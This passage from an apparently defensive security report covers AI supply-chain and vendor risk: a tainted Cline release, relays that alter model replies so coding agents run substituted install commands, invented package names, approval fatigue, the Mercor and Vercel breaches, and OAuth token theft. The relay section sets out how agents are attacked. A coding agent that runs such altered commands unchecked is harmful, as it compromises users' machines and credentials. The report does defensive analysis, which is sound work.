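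Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline acted only after he made it public on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

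The release installed OpenClaw without asking the user. Cline calls the payload benign and found no stolen data, but users ended up with an agent they hadn't chosen, which can have broad access to their computers. Blocking install scripts would have prevented this installation, though it would not have helped against LiteLLM's malware. StepSecurity points out that version 2.3.0 lacked the provenance record of legitimate releases, although Cline's account suggests these records began only with version 2.4.0.

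### Relays that can alter a model's replies

Some developers reach a model through a relay, which is in effect an AI gateway run by a stranger. Relays often offer a lower price or a choice of many models. Like any gateway, a relay can read everything that passes through it, even though the traffic is encrypted on either side. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that an agent can't tell whether a reply is the provider's own or a substitute. If the model's reply contains a command to install a package, the relay can substitute a different package, and the agent will run the altered command.

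In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine, or about 2%, inserted malicious code. Seventeen used or tried AWS credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet. The sample came from online shops and public communities, so the rate is weak evidence about established companies. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one relay behaved normally for the first 50 requests, long enough to pass a quick test.

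*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how four popular coding agents handle altered replies. None resisted them by default, and lists of allowed commands and review by a second model helped only partly. Providers could expose changes by signing each reply, but they don't offer this. Until they do, a firm should connect directly to the provider or through a gateway it runs itself.

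### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and wait for someone to install the package, a method known as slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent packages. In 576,000 code samples from 16 models released up to mid-2024, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models 21.7%.

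In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the package names against the live registries. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024, but DeepSeek's model matched the commercial ones. These rates may not apply to the more capable models released since.

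Small models still invent package names much more often than large ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named didn't exist. Letting the models look up real packages first reduced this to 11.5%.

An invented package name does harm only if someone has registered it, since otherwise the installation fails. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. If models invent 4% of the package names they mention, about one mention in 2,500 (0.04 × 0.01) would point to a registered package, and most of those packages may be harmless. This estimate is rough because attackers would prefer names that models repeat often. All five models invented the same 104 names. At least 23 of the names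 that models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries had since removed.

### Controls and their costs

An approved catalogue lists the tools, skills and extensions that agents may use, and the firm keeps copies of the approved versions in its own storage. Reviewers should read the descriptions as carefully as the code, and find the publisher through the vendor's own website. Checking the publisher this way could have exposed the false Postmark package, and a catalogue would have kept out unreviewed ClawHub skills. Reviews cause delays, however, and if one takes two weeks, employees will look for a way around it.

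A firm can pin a tool's description by storing a hash of the approved text and blocking the tool if the text changes. This catches hidden instructions that an operator adds later, but it would not have caught the Postmark attack, which changed only the code. To catch code changes, the firm has to pin the package too. It can't pin code on someone else's server, or data that a skill downloads each time it runs. Someone also has to approve every harmless rewording of a description.

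Separate credentials limit what one bad tool can take. A mail tool may need permission to send from one address, but it rarely needs to read the whole mailbox. The attack on Cline didn't affect its plugin for JetBrains editors because the plugin had its own publishing credentials. Separate credentials wouldn't have protected the emails that passed through the fake Postmark tool, since the tool needed access to those emails to function. They also give the firm more keys to issue and replace.

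Isolated execution means running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds the project's files but no personal passwords, and that can connect only to approved addresses. A password stealer running there would find little, but isolation would not protect a user who followed a fake prerequisite and pasted the command into a terminal outside it. The address list would not have stopped the copied emails in the Postmark case, because they left through Postmark's own service with the genuine mail. An isolated agent is also less useful, because it can't use the developer's logged-in browser or open a site that isn't on the list.

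An automatic check before each installation takes less of people's time. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, a program that verified the package's name, source and version, together with a short security instruction to the model, closed most of the gap. The checker should be an ordinary program rather than a model, so that text in a document can't persuade it to ignore its rules. It can also refuse any package that isn't in the catalogue, which blocks names the model has invented.

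### When people stop reading the prompts

Most coding agents can ask the user for approval before they run a command or install something. If an agent asks 60 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the developer will see a malicious request about once every 167 working days. By then the developer will have approved thousands of harmless requests and will probably approve the malicious one too.

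Many people turn off approval prompts. Of 440 coding sessions that passed through decoy relays set up by Liu, Shou and colleagues, 401 (91%) ran without asking for approval. People who use unknown relays may be less careful than most, but Fu and colleagues also describe automatic approval as the usual choice, because interruptions cancel much of the time that agents save. Help Net Security reports that one malicious relay altered commands only in sessions that didn't ask for approval.

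A single approval prompt can also fail to protect users if they have to accept it to get any work done. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q that let a project's configuration files run commands once the developer had agreed to trust the project. Someone who has just downloaded a project to work on it will usually agree.

A firm should therefore let the automatic check approve anything in the catalogue and block known bad sources, and ask a person only about new components. That might mean two questions a week instead of 60 a day. Each question should show who published the component, how long it has been public and which credentials it could reach. If the component could reach several systems, someone other than the developer who wants it should also have to approve it.

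## Judging whether a young vendor can be trusted with data

A firm can't inspect an online service the way it can read a package's code, scan a model file or try out an agent tool on an isolated machine, because the service runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor decides what to reveal. The firm has to rely on the vendor's certificates, written answers and track record, and a three-year-old company doesn't have much of a track record. The breach at Mercor in March 2026 is a useful test of such evidence, because Mercor's customers included some of the world's best-informed technology buyers.

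### What happened at Mercor

Three school friends founded Mercor in 2023. It recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI laboratories. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025.

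The work gave Mercor two kinds of sensitive data. Its experts supplied identity documents, recorded interviews and Social Security numbers. The laboratories' projects could reveal their closely guarded methods for selecting and labeling training data. Because competing laboratories used Mercor, one break-in could expose the secrets of several.

The malicious LiteLLM releases of 24 March stole credentials from machines that installed them, and Mercor had installed one. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which Massachusetts published, reports that an intruder was in some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. The notice describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool"; Mercor apparently confused it with Trivy, the scanner through which attackers had reached LiteLLM.

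Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code in that claim, and ComplianceHub.Wiki adds a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of stored files, including video interviews and passports. The total is possible, since copying four terabytes in six days takes an average of about 62 megabits a second, which an ordinary cloud server can manage. But Mercor has not confirmed the figure, and some news reports wrongly presented it as fact.

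In its closing statement of 25 June, Mercor (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. One of the first lawsuits proposed a class of more than 40,000 people. Both could be right, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor also said the breach had a very limited effect on customers' information because many customers work on their own platforms.

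Mercor says it discovered the activity quickly, but its own dates make this doubtful. PyPI quarantined the malicious releases on 24 March, and the intruder kept access for another six days. SecurityWeek reports that Lapsus$ listed Mercor on its leak site the following Monday, 30 March, which was the last day of the intrusion. The listing may have alerted Mercor, although the company could also have found the intruder independently that day. Mercor emailed its experts in early April. On 25 June, three months after the break-in began, it started telling affected individuals which of their data the intruder had taken.

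### What the breach cost Mercor

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI kept its projects running as it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which relies on reporting by WIRED. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor claimed in June that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory.

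The first lawsuits arrived on 1 April, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre later counted at least seven proposed class actions. In one, the plaintiff alleges that Mercor didn't use multi-factor authentication, encrypt sensitive data or monitor its systems for suspicious activity. Plaintiffs in another allege that monitoring software on contractors' computers took screenshots containing other companies' secrets, and that Mercor passed these on for AI training. The allegations remain unproven, and Mercor denies them and calls the claims speculative.

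Investors were less troubled. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that the company was discussing a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October, and Forge's *Mercor IPO* lists a funding round at that price in August. Since Mercor doubled in value despite losing a very large customer, a buyer shouldn't assume that fear of a breach will keep a fast-growing vendor careful.

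### The Mythos model and a contractor's login

Data stolen from one supplier can also help someone misuse another. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a programme limited to about a dozen launch partners and some 40 other organisations. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord channel had been using the model since the day it was announced.

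Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond that vendor or affected its own systems.

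According to Bloomberg's unnamed source and documents that Bloomberg saw, the group got in using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group then guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's earlier practices, according to the same account. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that some of the group's knowledge of those practices came from data that hackers had taken from Mercor.

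Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but they don't show how the group learned the address. Mercor's role is therefore less certain than the group's access.

If the source is right, information that looked harmless in Mercor's files became useful once someone combined it with a contractor's login. A vendor that reviews stolen files only for passwords and personal data could easily miss such information. The restricted model's address shouldn't have mattered much, because a valid login shouldn't let someone reach the model just by guessing where it is.

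### What each kind of evidence can show

Vendors usually offer a security certificate first. In America this is commonly a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's security controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy.

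In a SOC 2 Type I report, an auditor judges whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A new company can get a Type I report soon after writing its policies, so a buyer who sees "SOC 2" on a website learns little without knowing which type it is.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Certification means an outside auditor has checked how the vendor identifies risks and decides what to do about them. It normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between, and applies only to the parts of the business listed in its scope.

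| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Controls were suitably designed on one date | Whether staff followed them afterwards |
| SOC 2 Type II | The controls that the auditor tested worked over some months | Systems outside the scope, and changes since |
| ISO 27001 | The vendor has a process for managing risk | Whether a particular system can resist an attack |
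| Penetration test | What hired attackers could break into in the time they had | Systems they had no permission to attack |
| Questionnaire | What the vendor will state in writing | Whether the answers are true |
| Outside security rating | Faults visible from the internet, such as outdated servers | Internal permissions and stored tokens |
| References | How the vendor treats customers it is happy to name | The experience of customers who left |

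For a vendor that stores data, a recent Type II report is probably the most useful of these, if someone reads it. The system description shows whether the auditor examined the product the firm is buying. The test results list exceptions, which are cases where a control failed. Another part lists suppliers that the audit did not cover, often including the cloud host. Reports also usually list tasks that customers must do themselves, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave.

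Auditors test samples, so a clean result still allows for failures. Suppose a vendor is supposed to approve every change to its software, but skips approval for 5% of changes. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random will find no failure with probability

0.95^25 ≈ 28%.

If the vendor skips approval for only 2% of changes, the chance that the sample contains no unapproved changes rises to about 60%. Sampling is better at finding frequent lapses than rare ones, and an attacker may need only one unapproved change.

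### Delve and LiteLLM's certificates

LiteLLM displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials that it had obtained through Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing for such audits. Outside auditors have to issue the SOC 2 opinion and the ISO certificate, so Delve didn't certify anyone itself.

The plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit over the Mercor breach also name Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's summary of the complaint, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from identical templates, with the auditors' conclusions already written before customers had supplied any evidence. They also allege that Delve invented records of board meetings and security tests. Delve has denied faking compliance. It says it provides software and document templates, while independent auditors issue the final reports.

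LiteLLM left Delve after the March attack and said it would seek new certification through Vanta, a competitor. The plaintiffs treat the move as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate, but it is weak evidence because a company in LiteLLM's position would want to change providers whether or not the allegations were true. Mercor was not a Delve customer.

Even if the plaintiffs are right about Delve, an honest audit might not have prevented the LiteLLM compromise. The attackers got in through an unpinned scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline. The SOC 2 criteria require a company to control changes and manage risks from suppliers, but they don't specifically require it to pin its build tools. An auditor could have noticed the problem if the pipeline was in scope and someone examined that step, but could also have issued a report with no exceptions.

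A buyer can check for an invented audit fairly easily. The full report names the auditor, so the buyer can look up the firm's licence or accreditation and contact the firm. ComplianceHub.Wiki suggests extra scrutiny when a vendor got SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a health-privacy certification together for under $15,000 and in under 60 days. A low price doesn't prove fraud, especially for a company of ten people, but a Type II report can't cover six months of operation if the whole process took two months.

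### Whether young vendors are riskier

Most breach statistics sort companies by size rather than age, and the available figures show higher rates of reported attacks at larger companies. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, 43% of all businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 67% of medium-sized businesses and 74% of large ones. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that successful attacks on American listed companies were more common at larger and more visible ones.

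Neither source settles the question. The British survey counts phishing messages that did no damage, and large companies receive more of these and are better at noticing them. The American study covers listed companies, so it includes hardly any start-ups. A young company may also never discover a breach, in which case the breach won't appear in any dataset.

Large suppliers have had serious breaches. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product from Progress Software, which was founded in 1981. According to Nolan, the attack affected hundreds of organisations and nearly 100 million people. The same year, attackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, and a government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach.

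The case against young vendors is stronger on their ability to respond to a breach. Someone has to notice an intruder at any hour, replace every credential and tell customers what was taken. A large supplier can have staff on duty all night, but at a company of ten, the only person who understands the database may be asleep or on a plane. Cline, for example, responded late to a reported flaw and botched the response.

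Cutting off an intruder quickly greatly reduces the damage. If the four-terabyte claim is true and the intruder copied Mercor's data at a steady rate, cutting off access after one day would have limited the theft to about 0.7 terabytes. Mercor added round-the-clock detection and response after the breach. Small companies can get this service too, so a buyer can ask a young vendor for it before signing.

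Growth may be a better warning sign than age. Mercor was young, but it also held data on millions of people and worked with several of the most valuable AI companies at once. A two-year-old vendor that stores only meeting times poses much less risk. If a vendor's revenue has grown fivefold in six months, it makes sense to ask how many people worked on security at the start of that period and how many do now.

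### When a vendor closes or changes hands

Young companies are also more likely to go out of business. A vendor that runs out of money may leave customer data and working tokens on servers that nobody is updating.

A start-up's web domain can be a security risk after the company fails. In January 2025 Dylan Ayrey, of the security company Truffle Security, showed that someone who buys the lapsed domain can recreate former employees' email addresses and use them to log into services the start-up used, including chat and personnel systems.

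A failed company's records now also have a market value. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that Mercor began looking in August for start-ups that had closed or been sold, to buy their internal data for AI training. Offers reach hundreds of thousands of dollars for material that includes code, Slack messages, Google Drive files, emails and Zoom meetings. A vendor's chats and emails often contain its customers' information, so a contract that protects only the "customer database" leaves much of that information unprotected.

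Established vendors fail too. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the data-annotation company Sama, which had been in business since 2008, was liquidating its assets.

When a vendor is sold, its customers' data can pass to a company they would have rejected. In July, for example, Mercor bought Deeptune, an AI-training start-up. A Deeptune customer that had decided against Mercor after the breach would have had to review its contract. Contracts should therefore require notice before a sale and give customers the right to end the contract and have their data deleted.

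### What the law requires, and what JPMorgan asked for

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must check technology suppliers before signing, keep a register of the contracts and plan how to leave any supplier that supports an important function. Each contract must provide for the return of data if the supplier becomes insolvent. The firm remains responsible for its legal duties even when a supplier does the work.

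The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead puts duties on manufacturers. Since September 2026, they have had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must also inform affected users. Most other duties, including checks on outside components, begin in December 2027. The act covers software and devices sold in the EU, but mostly excludes online services that are not part of such a product.

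New York's Department of Financial Services requires the companies it regulates to have a written vendor policy that sets minimum security practices and requires regular reassessment of each vendor. They must report certain incidents within 72 hours, even when the incidents begin at a vendor. In October 2025 guidance, the department stressed that companies can't pass responsibility for compliance to a vendor, and recommended contract terms on whether a vendor may use their data to train AI.

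A firm outside finance may have none of these duties except those under privacy law. Even for a bank, the rules don't specify how much evidence is enough. In a 2025 letter partly about this, Patrick Opet asked JPMorgan's suppliers to put security ahead of new features and to provide continuous evidence that their controls work, rather than rely on annual compliance checks. Opet also warned that so many companies now depend on a few large providers that a failure at one could spread through the whole economy.

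Suppliers can fairly reply to the first request that customers reward features. A buyer that chooses the product with the most integrations and then complains about weak security has helped create the problem. Suppliers can also point out that every large customer sends its own questionnaire, so a small vendor may spend weeks a year answering the same questions in different words.

Opet's demands conflict to some extent. A ten-person company often can't afford to give every customer continuous evidence, as a giant supplier can. If buyers insist on it for every contract, more business will go to the few large providers whose dominance Opet criticised. Buyers would do better to ask for the most evidence from vendors with the widest access, whatever their size, and accept a short review for the rest. JPMorgan can also make demands that a buyer with 300 employees can't. If a vendor refuses to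 answer the smaller buyer, it can realistically only share less data or buy something else.

### A review in six questions

The order of the questions matters because a vendor can't lose data it never received, so the first answer may make the others much less important.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What data do you need? | "Full mailbox access gives the best results." | "Meeting titles, times and the recording. We don't need email." |
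| Who can see it? | "Only authorised personnel." | "Two support engineers, for one hour, after you approve the request. You can see the log." |
| Where do you keep our tokens? | "In an encrypted database." | "In a separate secrets store that only the calendar program can read. We replaced every token in a drill in September." |
| Who are your own suppliers? | "Industry-leading partners." | "These eleven companies. The list shows what each one receives, and we give 30 days' notice of changes." |
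| How will you warn us? | "As the law requires." | "By phone within 24 hours of suspecting a breach, even if we don't yet know the details." |
| How do you delete our data? | "You can close your account at any time." | "Within 30 days, and within 90 days from backups. We confirm it in writing, and the duty binds any buyer of the company." |

The strong answers contain details the firm can check, for example by asking to see the access log or the record of the September drill. Even then, an answer about token storage is less useful than a demonstration, because encryption alone won't stop an attacker who controls the running program.

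Questions about a vendor's suppliers should also cover open-source packages, which vendors rarely include on their supplier lists. Mercor's help pages mention Slack, Airtable, Notion and the login service Okta, as TechInformed reports, but the attack came through an open-source package. A buyer can ask for an SBOM, or ask, "Did you install LiteLLM on 24 March 2026, and how long did it take you to find out?" A vendor that can answer within a day probably has a working inventory of its software components. If it offers only a general assurance that it takes security seriously, that suggests it lacks one.

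The warning period should start when the vendor suspects a breach, not when it finishes investigating. Careful investigation takes time, and Mercor needed until 25 June to tell individuals which of their data the intruder had taken. But customers can replace stolen credentials without knowing every file the intruder opened, so they need the first warning much sooner.

Suppose the firm with the sales assistant puts these questions to the maker of the meeting note-taker, a two-year-old company with twelve employees. The vendor has only a SOC 2 Type I report, but it names its suppliers, shows its access log and offers a 24-hour warning. It admits that it requests mailbox access only to suggest follow-up messages, a feature the firm doesn't use. The firm could reasonably approve the product for routine sales calls without mailbox access, keep it out of meetings about staff or legal disputes,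 and ask for a Type II report within a year. If the vendor insisted on mailbox access, the firm should choose another product, even if the vendor had every certificate in the table.

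## Limiting the access that a vendor receives

Refusing the note-taker access to the mailbox protects the firm even if every answer the vendor gave was wrong. In many companies, though, an employee looks at a consent screen for a few seconds and decides how much access a vendor gets.

### What happens when an employee connects a service

Suppose an employee wants an AI service to work with the files in a Google account. Other providers use much the same steps.

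1. The employee clicks "Connect" on the vendor's site. The site sends the browser to Google with an ID for the vendor's app and a list of the scopes it wants.
2. Google logs the employee in, asking for a password and second factor if necessary. The vendor sees neither.
3. Google shows the consent screen, which turns each scope into a sentence, such as permission to see, edit, create and delete all files.
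4. If the employee agrees, Google sends the browser back to the vendor with a code that works once. The vendor's server exchanges this code for tokens, using a secret that belongs to its app.
5. The vendor stores the tokens and presents one whenever it wants to read or change something.

The vendor usually receives two tokens. *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (Agarwal, 2026) explains that Google ties both to the vendor's app and that the vendor keeps them on its own servers. The access token opens the files, and at Google it expires after about an hour. The refresh token lets the vendor get new access tokens without asking the employee again, and it can keep working for years. A thief normally needs the app's secret to use a refresh token, but the vendor's servers need the secret too, so a thief who breaks into those servers may well find it along with the token.

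Google checks the password and the second factor in step 2, before it issues the tokens, so whoever presents a token doesn't have to log in again. Changing the password may not disable a token either. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) states as a general rule that OAuth tokens survive password changes. One exception is that Google cancels a refresh token that covers Gmail when the user changes their password, but a token that covers only files or calendars keeps working. The reliable remedy is to revoke the grant itself.

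### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai makes AI agents for office work. In June 2025 it released AI Office Suite, a self-service product whose agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the agents could also act in users' other applications through a third-party service. The agents needed OAuth tokens to do this.

The only accounts of how the attacker got into Context.ai come from outside researchers. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* reports that Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords, infected an employee's computer in February 2026. The employee had been searching for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock, which sells data about such infections, calls this one the "likely" origin, mainly because it is the only Context.ai infection in its database. It also found that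 the employee had opened settings pages on Vercel's hosting platform, but the pages' addresses are for Context.ai's own project and don't show a way into Vercel's internal systems. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* treats the link as unconfirmed. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, but Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention an infected employee.

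According to the companies' own accounts, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike, warned one customer and closed the environment down. It didn't realise until April that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down a vendor's servers doesn't invalidate a copied token. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, notes that Context.ai hasn't disclosed whether it encrypted the tokens. If they were encrypted, the intruder must also have had access to the decryption key.

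One of the tokens belonged to a Vercel employee. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that each company partly blames the other. Both have a point, since Context.ai lost the token and Vercel apparently let one employee authorise it. According to The Hacker News (2026), it is unclear whether Vercel had approved the tool.

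According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. Neither company has explained how a token led to control of the whole Google account. The attacker may have used the login codes and password-reset links in the employee's mailbox.

Once inside, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads while it is being built or run. Developers often keep database passwords and API keys in them. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read it back, but Trend Micro notes that this option was off by default. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* quotes Vercel as saying it had no evidence that the attacker reached any variable marked sensitive.

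Vercel's bulletin describes the unmarked variables as values that "decrypt to plaintext", so they were encrypted, although Trend Micro contradicts itself on this point. The attacker had reached systems that could decrypt them. LiteLLM's gateway has the same weakness.

Customers therefore lost credentials for other services. Vercel first said that a "limited subset" of customers was affected and later added a small number of accounts, but it never gave a figure. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a customer with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 to check. Vercel warned that deleting a project doesn't cancel its keys. Trunk's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* describes how one customer responded to the uncertainty by replacing every key it had stored at Vercel, including the ones marked sensitive.

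Trend Micro also describes a customer who said OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach. The customer had kept that key only at Vercel. This is a single report, and it doesn't show when Vercel learned of the breach. The damage could have been much wider if the attacker had altered Next.js, a popular web framework that Vercel publishes. However, Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket to check its npm packages and found no tampering.

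Other claims come only from someone who tried to sell the data under the name ShinyHunters, a known extortion group. The seller claimed to have source code, databases and access keys. Computing's *Vercel breach linked to third-party tool as hackers claim data theft* reports that a sample contained details of 580 employee accounts. According to The Record, the seller demanded $2 million, and ShinyHunters denied involvement. A Google analyst quoted by CyberScoop thought the seller was probably an impostor.

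On 22 April Vercel said it had also found customer accounts with signs of "prior compromise" that predated the incident, and suggested malware or social engineering as possible causes. Vercel has since reworded this finding, which had sounded as if someone had broken into Vercel earlier. It now says that these accounts appear to be a separate matter, that the compromise doesn't seem to have started on Vercel's systems, and that it isn't evidence of an earlier Vercel incident. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

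### Salesloft Drift

A larger theft had happened the same way eight months earlier. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers of its maker, Salesloft, had connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they kept their sales and support records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* gives the company's explanation of how the theft began. Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

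*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat researchers, found that the attackers used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. They exported large volumes of Salesforce records and searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. The records were useful to them mainly because people had written credentials in them. The attackers also opened a very small number of Google mailboxes, but they could reach only the accounts that users had connected to Drift.

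Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Later accounts dropped the word "potentially". For example, Konthalapally writes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the attackers compromised the Salesforce systems of more than 700 organisations and that the tokens completely bypassed multi-factor login. The tokens did bypass the login, but they didn't always get the attackers in.

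### Why Okta kept its data and Cloudflare did not

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Okta, which sells login systems, had both connected Drift to Salesforce. The attackers tried stolen tokens against both companies.

According to Cloudflare's (2025) timeline, the attackers first logged in on 12 August at 22:14 UTC. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how the support staff handled cases and looked up Salesforce's limits on data requests. On 17 August at 11:11:56 they started a bulk export, which finished three minutes and 22 seconds later. They then deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

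The export contained the text of customers' support cases. Some customers had pasted credentials into their cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the export, and told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August.

At Okta the attackers had a token but couldn't use it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes this mainly to a setting that made Salesforce accept connections only from a list of approved network addresses, which didn't include the attackers' address. Other customers could have done the same, since Drift had published the addresses it used, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). Okta reports that its controls also protected it that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another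 supplier whose product connects to Salesforce.

Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, also lost data, so expertise alone didn't determine who was affected. Its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) lists the lost data as mostly business contact details, internal sales records and basic support data. Cloudflare now recommends address restrictions too.

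Okta admits that the setting took significant effort. It applied the restriction to people as well as programs, so all staff had to connect through a company network with fixed addresses. Many online services don't offer the setting. A small firm could start by restricting only the connected programs, which use a fairly fixed range of addresses.

The address list blocks a stolen token used from another computer, but these attackers had been inside Drift's own cloud environment, and Salesforce might have accepted requests sent from there. Okta doesn't discuss this weakness. The attackers probably saw no need to exploit it, because so many customers accepted connections from anywhere. As more customers restrict addresses, attackers will have a reason to work from inside the vendor's systems, where the vendor at least has a chance of noticing them.

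### What each control would have changed

| Control | Context.ai and Vercel | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator consent | Could have stopped the grant | Little change, since companies had chosen Drift |
| Narrow scopes | Could have kept the attacker out of mail | Could have protected support cases |
| Read-only access | Little change | Little change |
| Per-folder access | Would have exposed only chosen files | No direct equivalent, but Salesforce can limit access by record type |
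| Short token life | Helps if the attacker waited | Little change while attackers could collect new tokens |
| Tokens tied to a key | Stops a copied token, unless the thief has the key too | The same |
| Allowed addresses | Could have blocked use from elsewhere | Stopped the attempt at Okta |
| Separate account | Could have kept the tool away from the employee's Vercel access | Helps only if the account has few rights |
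| Secrets out of reach | Apparently protected variables marked sensitive | Would have left no keys in support cases |

An administrator-consent requirement prevents employees from connecting an outside app to a work account until the company has approved it. Google and Microsoft both offer this control and let companies exempt low-risk apps, such as those that request only a name and email address for login. The control works only if the administrator checks the scopes each app requests. An administrator who quickly approves every tool because it looks useful would have approved AI Office Suite too.

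Narrow scopes would have made more difference in the Drift case. Cloudflare used the chat agent to let website visitors contact the company. Such a tool may need to create a record of each conversation, but it probably doesn't need to read years of support cases. If the connection had only been able to add records, the attackers would have had very little to export.

Restricting vendors to read-only access would have prevented almost nothing here, because the attackers mostly wanted to read data. But it protects against someone who wants to delete files or send mail in an employee's name.

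Per-folder access is more useful. Google's drive.file scope gives an app access only to the files a user opens or creates with that app. An office assistant with this scope can still build a presentation from three documents the user picks, and a thief gets those three documents and the presentation instead of the whole drive.

Short-lived tokens help when a thief waits before using them. If Context.ai's tokens had expired after a day, a thief who copied them in March and tried them a week later would have got nothing. The refresh token is the one that needs a limit, which many companies miss because their access tokens already expire within the hour. Even a five-minute limit wouldn't stop a prepared attacker, since the final export from Cloudflare took less than four minutes.

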